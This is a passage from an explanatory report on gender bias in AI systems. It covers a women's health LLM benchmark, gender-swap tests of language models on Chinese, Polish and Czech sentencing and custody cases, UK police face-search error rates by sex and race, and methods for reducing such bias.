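A chatbot can also give a woman poor advice because it lacks medical knowledge about women. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 96 questions about women's health and found that the models failed about 60% of the time. GPT-5 did best, with 53.1% of its answers approved, and the small Ministral 8B did worst, with 27.1%.

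The 60% failure rate comes from questions that the researchers kept because a model had already answered them badly, so it does not measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. A group of 17 clinicians, pharmacists and researchers wrote 345 questions, and one randomly chosen model answered each. The paper counts 249 of those answers (72%) as correct, and the other 96 questions became the benchmark. The share of correct answers may have been lower, because the experts originally submitted 143 faulty answers and a quality review excluded 47 of them. Some of the 47 were duplicates or were not specific to women, and others contained errors that the reviewers considered too minor. If all 143 count as failures, the models answered 59% of the questions correctly.

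The scoring could also undercount mistakes. A single evaluator rejected an answer only if it repeated the error that the experts had found in the original answer, so an approved answer could contain a different error. The lead researchers work at Lumos AI, the company that organised the benchmark.

Nine of the 96 questions tested whether a model recognised that a patient needed urgent care. Gruber and colleagues call missed urgency a weakness of every model they tested, but nine questions are too few to compare models reliably. In an example from emergency medicine, a patient had severe breathlessness, fluid in the lungs and high blood pressure, and a scan had detected two heart tones. The experts expected the model to recognise that the patient was pregnant, but it recommended enalaprilat, a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and listed pregnancy only as a general reason to avoid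 the drug.

This error was serious, but it was not unequal treatment of the same case, because the correct answer depended on the patient being a woman. Unlike a gender-swap test, this benchmark measures whether a model knows facts that apply to women. A model could fail many of its questions and still give a woman and a man with identical headaches the same advice. It could also know a lot about pregnancy and menopause but tell only the man to go to the ER.

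The benchmark contains no comparable questions about men's health, so it cannot show whether models do worse on women's health than on men's. Gruber and colleagues suggest that the lack of research on women has left gaps in the models' training data, but they did not examine that data. Some of the errors they found, such as outdated treatment guidelines, could also occur in answers about men's health.

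A newer benchmark, *WHBench* (2026), covers ten women's health topics with 47 questions, each designed to expose a particular weakness. The scoring criteria include whether an answer accounts for unequal access to care. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 72.1%, and every model did poorly on social factors that affect health. The questions and scoring differ from the earlier benchmark's, so the higher score does not show how much models have improved.

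## Sentencing and child-custody answers from language models

Researchers have also run gender-swap tests on simulated legal decisions, asking language models to sentence defendants or divide children's time between separating parents. The results were mixed. In Chinese criminal cases, six models gave women longer sentences than men, three gave them shorter ones and three showed no clear difference. Tests on Polish theft cases found almost no significant gender gap. In tests on a Czech divorce, models tended to give a mother more time with the children than a father with the same problem.

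### How courts treat women and men

Real courts are often more lenient with women, particularly those with family responsibilities, according to research cited by Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments Across Gender, Family Status*. Their companion paper, *Bias or Justice?* (2025), cites a Lithuanian study in which men received longer prison sentences for theft on average.

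Such gaps have several competing explanations. Judges may see women as less dangerous or less to blame. They may want to spare children the loss of their main carer, which would help more women than men. The cases may also differ, because people convicted of the same offence can have different criminal records or have played different parts in the crime. Researchers who compare court records can adjust only for differences the records contain.

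Decisions made before sentencing also complicate the comparison. *Bias or Justice?* describes German research in which prosecutors more often dropped minor theft cases against men because the men had received other sentences, while women were more likely to be fined. A count of dropped cases would leave out those other sentences and make the system look lenient towards men.

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) reports that Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, although Czech law on the care of children is gender-neutral. Custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4% over the same period. These are raw shares, so they do not show how courts treated mothers and fathers in similar circumstances.

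A gender-swap test avoids much of this difficulty by keeping the rest of the case the same, but this also means its results are not directly comparable with average gaps in court records. Models also do not necessarily share judges' biases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. The experiment did not vary gender.

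### Sentences in Chinese criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started from 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and chose 65 attributes that should not normally affect sentencing. Some describe the defendant or victim, such as gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity and wealth. Others describe the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one attribute at a time by inserting a statement such as "Defendant is female", which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. They left out crimes for which the attribute matters in law, as a defendant's occupation can in bribery cases.

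Sixteen models were told to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and give a prison sentence in months. The main results come from 15 of these models, run at a temperature of 0.

Inconsistency, the simplest of the three measures, is the share of cases in which changing an attribute changed the output. It ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17%. As with the lists of diagnoses for women and men, some of these changes may be due to random variation, which can occur even at temperature 0. The measure does not subtract this variation.

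To measure bias, they looked for changes in a consistent direction, using this regression for each attribute:

log(sentence + 1) = constant + b × attribute + case effect + error

The case effect accounts for differences in how serious the crimes are, so b compares versions of the same case. Except for very short sentences, e^b is roughly the ratio between the sentences in the two versions. If b is 0.108 for women, a woman gets about 40 months where a man gets 36.

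With 96 comparisons per model and a significance threshold of 10%, about 10 would be significant by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of finding at least k significant results if there were no bias:

p = sum from l = k to 96 of C(96, l) × 0.1^l × 0.9^(96 − l)

Here C(96, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of 96. The models had between 12 and 39 significant results, and only LFM 40B, with 12, was within the range expected by chance. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which they may not be, but most of the models far exceeded the expected number.

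The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far a model's sentences are from the real ones for each group. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both sexes, since it is wrong by 50 months each time. This measure treats the human judgement as correct, as did the chest X-ray tests that relied on radiologists' reports.

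None of the models was close to replacing a judge. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so sentences that were far too long must account for much of the percentage error.

### Gender in the Chinese results

Hu and colleagues write that, where a defendant's gender had a significant effect, models generally treated women more leniently. The detailed results in their appendix contradict this:

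| Model | Women's sentences compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer |
| Mistral NeMo | 8% longer |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 7% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | 6% longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 4% longer |
| GLM 4 | 3% shorter |
| Phi 4 | 3% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFM 7B, Mistral Small 3 | No significant difference |

The percentages are converted from the published coefficients. All nine differences are significant at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The direction of the difference varies by model, even between the two Qwen models. None of the 12 models gave non-binary defendants significantly different sentences from those it gave men.

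There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the six models that gave women longer sentences were also the only ones that gave defendants from ethnic minorities significantly shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants, by 6% to 13%. Hu and colleagues do not explain this overlap, and it could mean that something about the prompts or the coding affected both results. Second, the inserted sentence sometimes contradicted other facts in the case. The researchers told the models to follow it, but a file that describes a man and then calls the defendant female is not quite the same as a file about a woman.

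Hu and colleagues support their claim of leniency by citing a study of jurors in a child sexual abuse case. Those jurors are a weak comparison for Chinese judges, who sentence people for many kinds of crime.

They also changed the gender of the other people in the case. These are the numbers of models with a significant difference at the 10% level:

| Person described as a woman instead of a man | Longer sentence | Shorter sentence |
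|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 6 | 3 |
| Victim | 2 | 1 |
| Judge | 1 | 4 |
| Prosecutor | 0 | 3 |
| Defence lawyer | 0 | 0 |

The counts are minimums, because the appendix does not list every result for every model. An audit that changed only the defendant's gender would miss the effects of the victim's, prosecutor's and judge's gender. The victim's gender mostly had small effects, the largest in DeepSeek R1 32B, which gave 5% longer sentences when the victim was a woman. The prosecutor's gender sometimes had a larger effect than the defendant's, and LFM 7B gave 14% shorter sentences when the prosecutor was a woman. Seven models gave significantly shorter sentences when the judge was non-binary, and none gave longer ones.

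More accurate models tended to have more significant biases. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn unfair patterns along with the rest of human sentencing. But very inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them, which could partly explain the link between accuracy and bias. Newer and larger models were no fairer. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and all dated from January 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) praises the dataset's rigour but notes that it covers only the Chinese legal system.

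### Theft cases in Poland

In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka found much less evidence of a gender gap when they tested models on a Polish case. They wrote an indictment in Polish for theft from a shop, which carries between three months and five years in prison. They invented 50 people and wrote a male and a female version of each, with every number of children from zero to five. They then asked Llama 2 and Mixtral for a sentence in each of the 600 resulting prompts. They also varied the value of the stolen item from 1,000 to 10,000 złoty.

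*Bias or Justice?* describes a similar experiment with three models and a stolen smartphone. Average prison sentences for women were shorter in all five comparisons, but none of the differences was significant:

| Experiment | Model | Women, months | Men, months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and children | Llama 2 70B | 5.53 | 5.67 | 0.27 |
| Gender and children | Mixtral | 6.78 | 7.51 | 0.31 |
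| Smartphone | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.18 |
| Smartphone | Mixtral | 6.58 | 8.86 | 0.10 |
| Smartphone | Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 | 4.97 | 0.67 |

The only significant gap was in suspended sentences, which keep offenders out of prison unless they break certain conditions. With Llama 3.3, these averaged 23.4 months for men and 20.9 for women (p = 0.012). The smartphone experiment included six such comparisons, and correcting for all six would lower the significance threshold to 0.008, which this result would not meet.

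The experiments by Struniawski and colleagues could easily have missed a modest gap between the models' sentences for women and men, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove, as they claim, that the models sentence both alike. Mixtral's sentences for men were 11% longer in one experiment and 35% longer in the other, but its sentences also varied widely between nearly identical cases, from zero to 40 months for men alone in the smartphone experiment. Hu and colleagues could detect differences of 3% because they compared versions of the same case across many more cases.

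The abstract of *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability* reports significant disparities, "particularly in how female defendants with children are treated", but the results section contains no separate test for mothers. For women and men together, Llama 2's average sentence rose from 5.28 months for defendants without children to 5.90 months for those with five. Courts that treat parenthood as a reason for leniency do the opposite. Mixtral showed no significant effect.

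Even the result for Llama 2 is doubtful. The paper gives the same averages, correlation (0.159) and p-values for the effect of the item's value as for this result, which suggests the researchers reported one set of figures twice. The main p-value for the item's value with Mixtral also fits a comparison of six groups, as there were for children, rather than ten price levels. Neither effect can be relied on without the original data.

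The researchers discarded about 6% of the answers as unusable. One was a short piece of computer code that set the sentence at 6 if the defendant was female and 8 otherwise. Excluding it from the averages was reasonable, but it is the most explicit example of gender bias in the experiment, and an audit that ignores malformed answers would miss it.

### Sexual orientation

The effect of sexual orientation seems to depend heavily on the case and the instructions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) reports that, across 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The disparities were concentrated in scenarios where the context made sexual orientation stand out. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them.

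None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a lawyer who read only the stated reasons would have seen no sign of a disparity. Detecting it would require comparing the sentences the models gave.

In the Chinese cases, the effect was mostly reversed. Four models gave gay or bisexual defendants sentences 1% to 5% longer than those of heterosexual defendants, but DeepSeek R1 32B gave gay defendants sentences 3% shorter. The two studies used different models, crimes and legal systems, so an average over one set of offences is a poor guide to how a model will treat the same group for another set.

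### A Czech divorce

The clearest signs of a disadvantage for men come from family law. Harašta and colleagues at Masaryk University described a couple from Brno, Adam and Eve, who separate and cannot agree on arrangements for their two children. Both work full-time. Eve is three years younger, earns slightly less and took parental leave with both children. A neutral version calls them Parent1 and Parent2 but keeps every other fact, so Parent2 has Eve's history.

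To each version, the researchers added one of nine problems affecting one parent, and asked what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent under Czech law. They put every combination to four models 20 times, for a total of 2,880 answers, of which 2,494 were usable. The table gives the average share of time for the parent with the problem:

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
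|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, treated with medication | 47% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Injecting heroin | 15% | 13% | 19% | 16% |
| Heavy drinking | 30% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Secret debts | 48% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Gaming through most nights | 39% | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Physically harming the children | 3% | 19% | 2% | 7% |
| Physically harming the other parent | 22% | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Controlling the children's contacts | 36% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
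| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 43% | 63% | 46% | 59% |

Eve received more custody time than Adam for every problem except heroin use. That exception was mainly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave her 5% and him 19%. For depression and debt, the averages were close to an equal split.

Part of the gap would exist without any names. When a parent moved the children to Prague, Parent2 received 13 points more than Parent1, probably because Parent2 had been the main carer when the children were small. A court might consider that history relevant whatever the parent's gender, though a model might also take it as a hint that Parent2 is the mother. Subtracting the neutral gap from the named one gives a better estimate of what the names and pronouns added:

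| Model | Eve minus Adam | Parent2 minus Parent1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 points | −1 point | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 points | 3 points | 0 points |

Harašta and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 gave Eve an average of 40.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the neutral baseline, Parent2. These averages show no sign that the mother's name helped her, and they contradict the paper's statement that all four models gave Eve more time than the baseline.

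Claude's large gap comes entirely from the last four problems in the list. Its most surprising result is for a parent who repeatedly injures the children, where it gave Eve an average of 67% of the custody time and Adam 8%, while both neutral parents received about 3%. Eve's share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

A recording error could explain some of these figures. The models gave a percentage for each parent, and a script then extracted the share for the parent with the problem. The paper does not show how the script did this. Claude's recorded share for Eve was 68% when the problem was violence against the other parent and 60% when it was controlling behaviour. If the script had recorded Adam's share by mistake, Eve's true shares would be 32% and 40%, close to the 30% and 38% for Parent2.

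GPT-5 nano's results raise the same suspicion. Its average of 5.5% when Eve harms the children, with a standard deviation of 22, is consistent with one answer of about 100% and almost all the others at zero. The models may really have given these answers, but the researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful answers, so the figures are hard to check.

Harašta and colleagues call the study exploratory for other reasons. They calculated only averages and standard deviations, without significance tests, and plan a full analysis later. The description always named Adam first, and order can influence a model's answer. Some of the problems, such as violence, are stereotypically male and could suggest a gender even in the neutral version. Eight units of alcohol a day may also affect a smaller person more. The study covers one family, and every prompt included a problem, so it does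 not show how the models would divide time between two ordinary parents.

### Judging whether something is fair

A preference for one gender can also appear in everyday moral judgements. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences about what someone deserves, such as a raise for working hard. They wrote 27 versions of each, changing the pronoun or adding a phrase such as "as a woman", and asked nine models to label all 14,850 sentences fair or unfair. Their measure of bias is:

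difference = share of group 2's sentences judged fair − share of group 1's sentences judged fair

Every model judged women's sentences fair more often than men's. The gap ranged from 2.4 percentage points for the smallest DeepSeek model to 14.0 for Gemma 2. Most models judged non-binary people's sentences fair even more often than women's. GPT-4o mini judged them fair 5.2 points more often than women's and 9.8 points more often than men's. The paper gives larger gaps for Grok 4, but several of them are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one set may be a copying error.

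Half of the original sentences make unreasonable claims, so judging a group's sentences fair more often does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Grok 4, the most accurate model, was right about 76.6% of the women's sentences, 74.6% of the men's and 73.7% of the non-binary people's. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that models associate non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion, but did not test this.

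Grammar sometimes had a larger effect than gender. Llama 3.2 3B judged sentences about a third person fair 36 points more often than sentences addressed to "you". Wording could also distort legal tests, where changing a person's gender can change names and pronouns too. The results cannot replace a test of criminal sentencing, because a model that more readily agrees that a woman deserves a raise may still give her a longer prison term.

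### Whether courts use language models for these decisions

None of these studies documents a court that lets a language model set a sentence or divide custody. Struniawski and colleagues found little direct evidence that anyone uses the models to issue sentences, although lawyers have used them to do research and prepare briefs. Courts do use statistical tools to estimate the risk of reoffending, such as COMPAS in the United States, but these are not language models and raise separate questions about gender.

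Language models may still influence judges indirectly. Dai and Lin of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies write that a growing number of models assist judges with legal tasks. These could include summarising evidence or drafting part of a judgment, where gender bias would be harder to notice than in a proposed sentence length. Defence lawyers could also take a model's advice on strategy. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) have begun to study this in *The biased co-counsel*, using 90 runs of a simulated sexual assault case under Greek law in which ChatGPT-5 acts for the defence.

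People without a lawyer are the most likely to rely on answers like those in the Czech study. Harašta and colleagues point out that a chatbot may be their first or only source of legal information and can shape what they expect from a court. A father told he should have the children 30% of the time might accept a poor settlement, and a mother told she should have them 70% of the time might refuse a reasonable one. Court records would not show either case as a decision by AI. The study did not follow any parents, so nobody knows how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by giving separating parents either version of an answer and comparing the settlements they would accept.

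## Face search by police in the United Kingdom

British police search for faces with a specialised network, not a foundation model. The network only scores how alike two faces are. But police use it in real investigations, unlike the language models in the sentencing tests, and a public laboratory has measured its errors by sex and race together. The laboratory found far more false matches in searches for Black women than in searches for Black men or white people of either sex.

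Police run the searches on the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. It holds about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations, and police search them about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. These searches happen after an incident. Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, is a separate system.

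A search begins with a photograph of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or video doorbell. The network turns the face into an embedding and compares it with those of the stored photographs. The system gives each stored face a similarity score and ranks the faces from most to least similar. An officer sees a limited number of candidates and, if police have set a threshold, only those that score above it. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence before acting.

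### How one threshold produces unequal errors

A false positive occurs when police search for someone who isn't in the database and the system still returns a face above the threshold. If p is the chance that one stranger's photograph scores that high, and N is the number of photographs the person could be confused with, then:

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the network gives women's faces more similar embeddings than men's. At a given threshold, the chance that photographs of two different people falsely match might be one in a million for women and one in ten million for men. With 30,000 stored photographs of each sex, 3% of searches for women outside the database would return a false match, compared with 0.3% of searches for men outside it.

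A threshold high enough to cut both values of p to a tenth would reduce the rates to about 0.3% and 0.03%. Women would still have ten times the rate, but very few searches for either sex would produce a false match. The system would also reject more correct matches, especially from poor photographs. The rates also depend on the number of stored photographs. If the database held 300,000 men and 30,000 women, the original threshold would give both sexes a rate of 3%. The formula holds only if comparisons are independent, so it is only a rough guide to a real system.

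### The 2025 test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software in the national database, version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from an earlier test it did for London's Metropolitan Police on another company's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets, about half of them women. They were photographed indoors and outdoors with cameras and phones, and also took selfies.

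The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex for Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, it added a custody-style photograph of the volunteer to the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The table gives the share of those 3,914 searches that returned a false match at four thresholds. Its last row gives the share of correct matches found.

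| Person searched for | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Men | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
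| Correct matches found, everyone | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches and still found 91.9% of the people who were in the database.

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women account for the whole gap between the sexes. Weighting the published rates by the number of volunteers gives about 1.2% for Asian and white women together and 1.4% for men of all three groups. At the two lower thresholds, women had more false matches than men in every group, though the laboratory did not test whether those differences were statistically significant.

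The gap between Black women and Black men at 0.80 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall gap between women and men is less certain, because its p-value of 0.025 would not be statistically significant after correction for the six main comparisons in the laboratory's table. False matches also varied by age, occurring in 5.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% of searches for those over 41.

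Some widely repeated ratios from the test are less certain than the gap itself. Wilding and Boffey, in an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from a parliamentary committee to the Home Secretary, gives the same ratio for Asian and white faces. But the rate for white people was 0.04%, with a standard error of the same size, which suggests that all the false positives among white people came from a single volunteer. One more false match could have halved either ratio. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and has a margin of error from about 5% to 15%, well above the rate for white people or Black men.

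The pattern of errors was different at a high threshold of 0.9. The software found 90.1% of the Black women who were in the database and 83.0% of the Black men, a difference just short of statistical significance. A missed match may not harm a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

### Who appears in the results

A false match harms the person whose stored photograph appears in the results, who could become a suspect, rather than the person in the crime-scene photograph. Most false candidates share the race and sex of the person searched for, so the demographics of the people police search for affect who is at risk.

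The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match the race and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. In the table, the arrest shares are calculated from the figures the laboratory used, and the other columns give each group's share of the false candidates ranked first.

| Group | Share of arrests | False candidates, no threshold | False candidates, threshold 0.70 |
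|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of arrests. Men are still the majority of false candidates because police search for them much more often. The threshold makes the relative imbalance worse but reduces the number of false matches for everyone. With this mix of searches, only 13% of searches for people who are not in the database return any candidate.

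These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, but the real database has a different mix. It also holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, so the same threshold should produce more false matches. If most of the stored photographs are of white men, the chance of a false match would rise most in searches for white men, which could narrow the gap, but the laboratory did not measure this.

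### Training data and other causes

Many people attribute such gaps to training data with too few women or too few people with dark skin. This explanation draws heavily on Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two common face datasets. These error rates do not apply to police searches, which try to recognise individuals rather than guess their gender.

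In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face matching algorithms and found more false positives for women than for men across algorithms and datasets, with larger differences by race. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, which suggests that training data affects the racial gaps. NIST has since recorded improvement in Cognitec's newer software, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police use a version from 2020, and the company has since reached version 5.9. Better accuracy may not narrow the gap between women and men, so the newer version would need its own test by sex and race.

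The evidence that balancing training data by sex would help is weak. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained a face recognition network 42 times with different proportions of women and men. Training on equal numbers of each did not make the network equally accurate for both, as in some of the chest X-ray experiments. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women.

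The British test cannot settle the question, because it compared outputs from one finished product and did not examine its training data. It does rule out a surplus of Black women's photographs as the cause of their high rate, because the test database had equal numbers of photographs from each group. It also rules out blurred security footage, because the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, with both eyes visible. Differences in the quality of the stored custody photographs remain a possible cause, because the laboratory did not report quality by race or sex.

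Poor photographs can still make the problem worse because they lower the scores of correct matches, which encourages police to lower the threshold and accept more false matches. A Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's article on poor-quality images in Scotland.

A search can falsely match only people whose photographs are stored. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that police were probably holding several million custody images unlawfully. Deleting a person's photograph removes their risk of a false match, however biased the algorithm is.

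### What police knew about the threshold

In 2022, Home Office tests of the updated software had already found more false positives for women than for men, along with seven times as many correct matches as before. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of the laboratory's finding that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under.

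The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. The council acknowledged in its documents that this greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing investigative leads. The council reversed the decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed about 7% of correct matches, far less than the fall police reported. The photographs police use may be much worse than the volunteers', in which case police probably lost many useful leads, or many of the extra matches at the lower threshold may have been false. Police could have checked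 a sample of the lost matches to find out, and the answer matters to any argument that the lower threshold's benefits outweighed its harms.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office said that, at the setting police used, more than 99% of searches for someone in the database found that person. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, one in ten searches for Black women outside the database returned a false match, and at 0.75 more than a third did. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office said the problem arose therefore probably included the setting police used every day.

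The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias until late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### The replacement algorithm

When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The department had also bought a new algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory tested separately in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). According to the Home Office, police can use the new algorithm at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between demographic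 groups.

This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the old algorithm also had such settings for false positives. At a setting of 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. The setting police choose matters more, as does the number of correct matches the algorithm finds at that setting. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government whether it would restrict police to the settings without significant bias, and whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm.

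Wilding and Boffey had reported that the new algorithm would come into use in 2026, but in November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could begin adopting it in 2027. This implies that most were still using the old one. The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than a test of a few hundred volunteers can support. It also plans to set up an independent watchdog and to require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race.

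### Wrongful arrests

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the police council's documents. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later drew attention to allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. It cited a Guardian report from February 2026 about an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. Live cameras also misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, who says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Police did not arrest him, and the cameras use a different system from the national database.

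The best-known case involving a woman comes from the United States. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking in February 2023 (Kashmir Hill, New York Times, August 2023). A face search had matched security footage to an old photograph of her, and the victim had then picked her out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A face search selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness or officer who checks the match by comparing photographs may repeat the software's mistake, as the victim did here.

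An individual case cannot show that bias caused an error, because even an unbiased system sometimes matches the wrong person. Few known cases involve women, but this does not show that the software is fair to them. Women accounted for 15% of the arrests used in the laboratory's estimate and about 27% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Men would therefore probably make up most of the people wrongly arrested even if the software made more errors per search for women.

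The laboratory measured only the software's output, not how often officers caught its mistakes. The committee asked the Home Office how many people police had arrested after face recognition misidentified them. To measure bias in those arrests, police would also need to record the sex and race of the people they searched for, the candidates the software returned and the candidates they investigated.

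## Methods for reducing gender bias and what they cost

A developer can try to reduce a gender gap by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model, and users can change how they apply it. Changes made after training usually take fewer resources, and they work even on models whose training data is secret. Most methods have a drawback, such as lower accuracy or more false alarms for one sex. Researchers have tested few of them on real clinical or legal decisions.

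### Changing the data

One way to balance text is to add gender-swapped copies of its sentences. This reduced bias in the BabyLM experiments but made the corpus much larger, and the experiments used small models trained on general text. In medical text, automatic swapping would produce descriptions of men with ovarian cancer and could make lupus look equally common in both sexes.

*Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Schaefer and Roberts, 2025) avoided this problem by changing only pronouns that refer to people described by their occupation. The study used 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980 in PubMed, a database of medical research. A version of Llama 3.1 identified who each pronoun referred to and classified that person as a worker, a patient, an author or something else. Software then replaced "he" or "she" with "they" for workers but left pronouns for patients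 and trial participants unchanged, because their sex can matter medically. In a check of 250 pronouns, the model labelled 95 as occupational and was wrong about one.

The researchers trained one copy of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on the original abstracts and another on the edited ones. They then hid the pronouns in 50 later sentences about medical workers. The model trained on edited text chose a neutral pronoun 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model, although the editing changed fewer than 0.4% of the abstracts. The rate was 100% for physicians and surgeons but only 30% for nurses, who appeared least often in the edited abstracts. The rates for each occupation are rough because each is based on ten sentences. The test measured only pronouns, so it does not show whether the edited text would improve a diagnosis or weaken the model's association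 between nurses and women.

Developers can generate extra images of under-represented patients. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator and added its output to the training data for disease classifiers. On chest X-rays, the comparison classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. With FairGen's images, the AUROC for men rose to 0.74. They report that the gap narrowed mainly because results for men improved, not because results for women got worse. Men make up about 60% of CheXpert, which supplied most of the real images, so a shortage of men probably does not explain the original gap.

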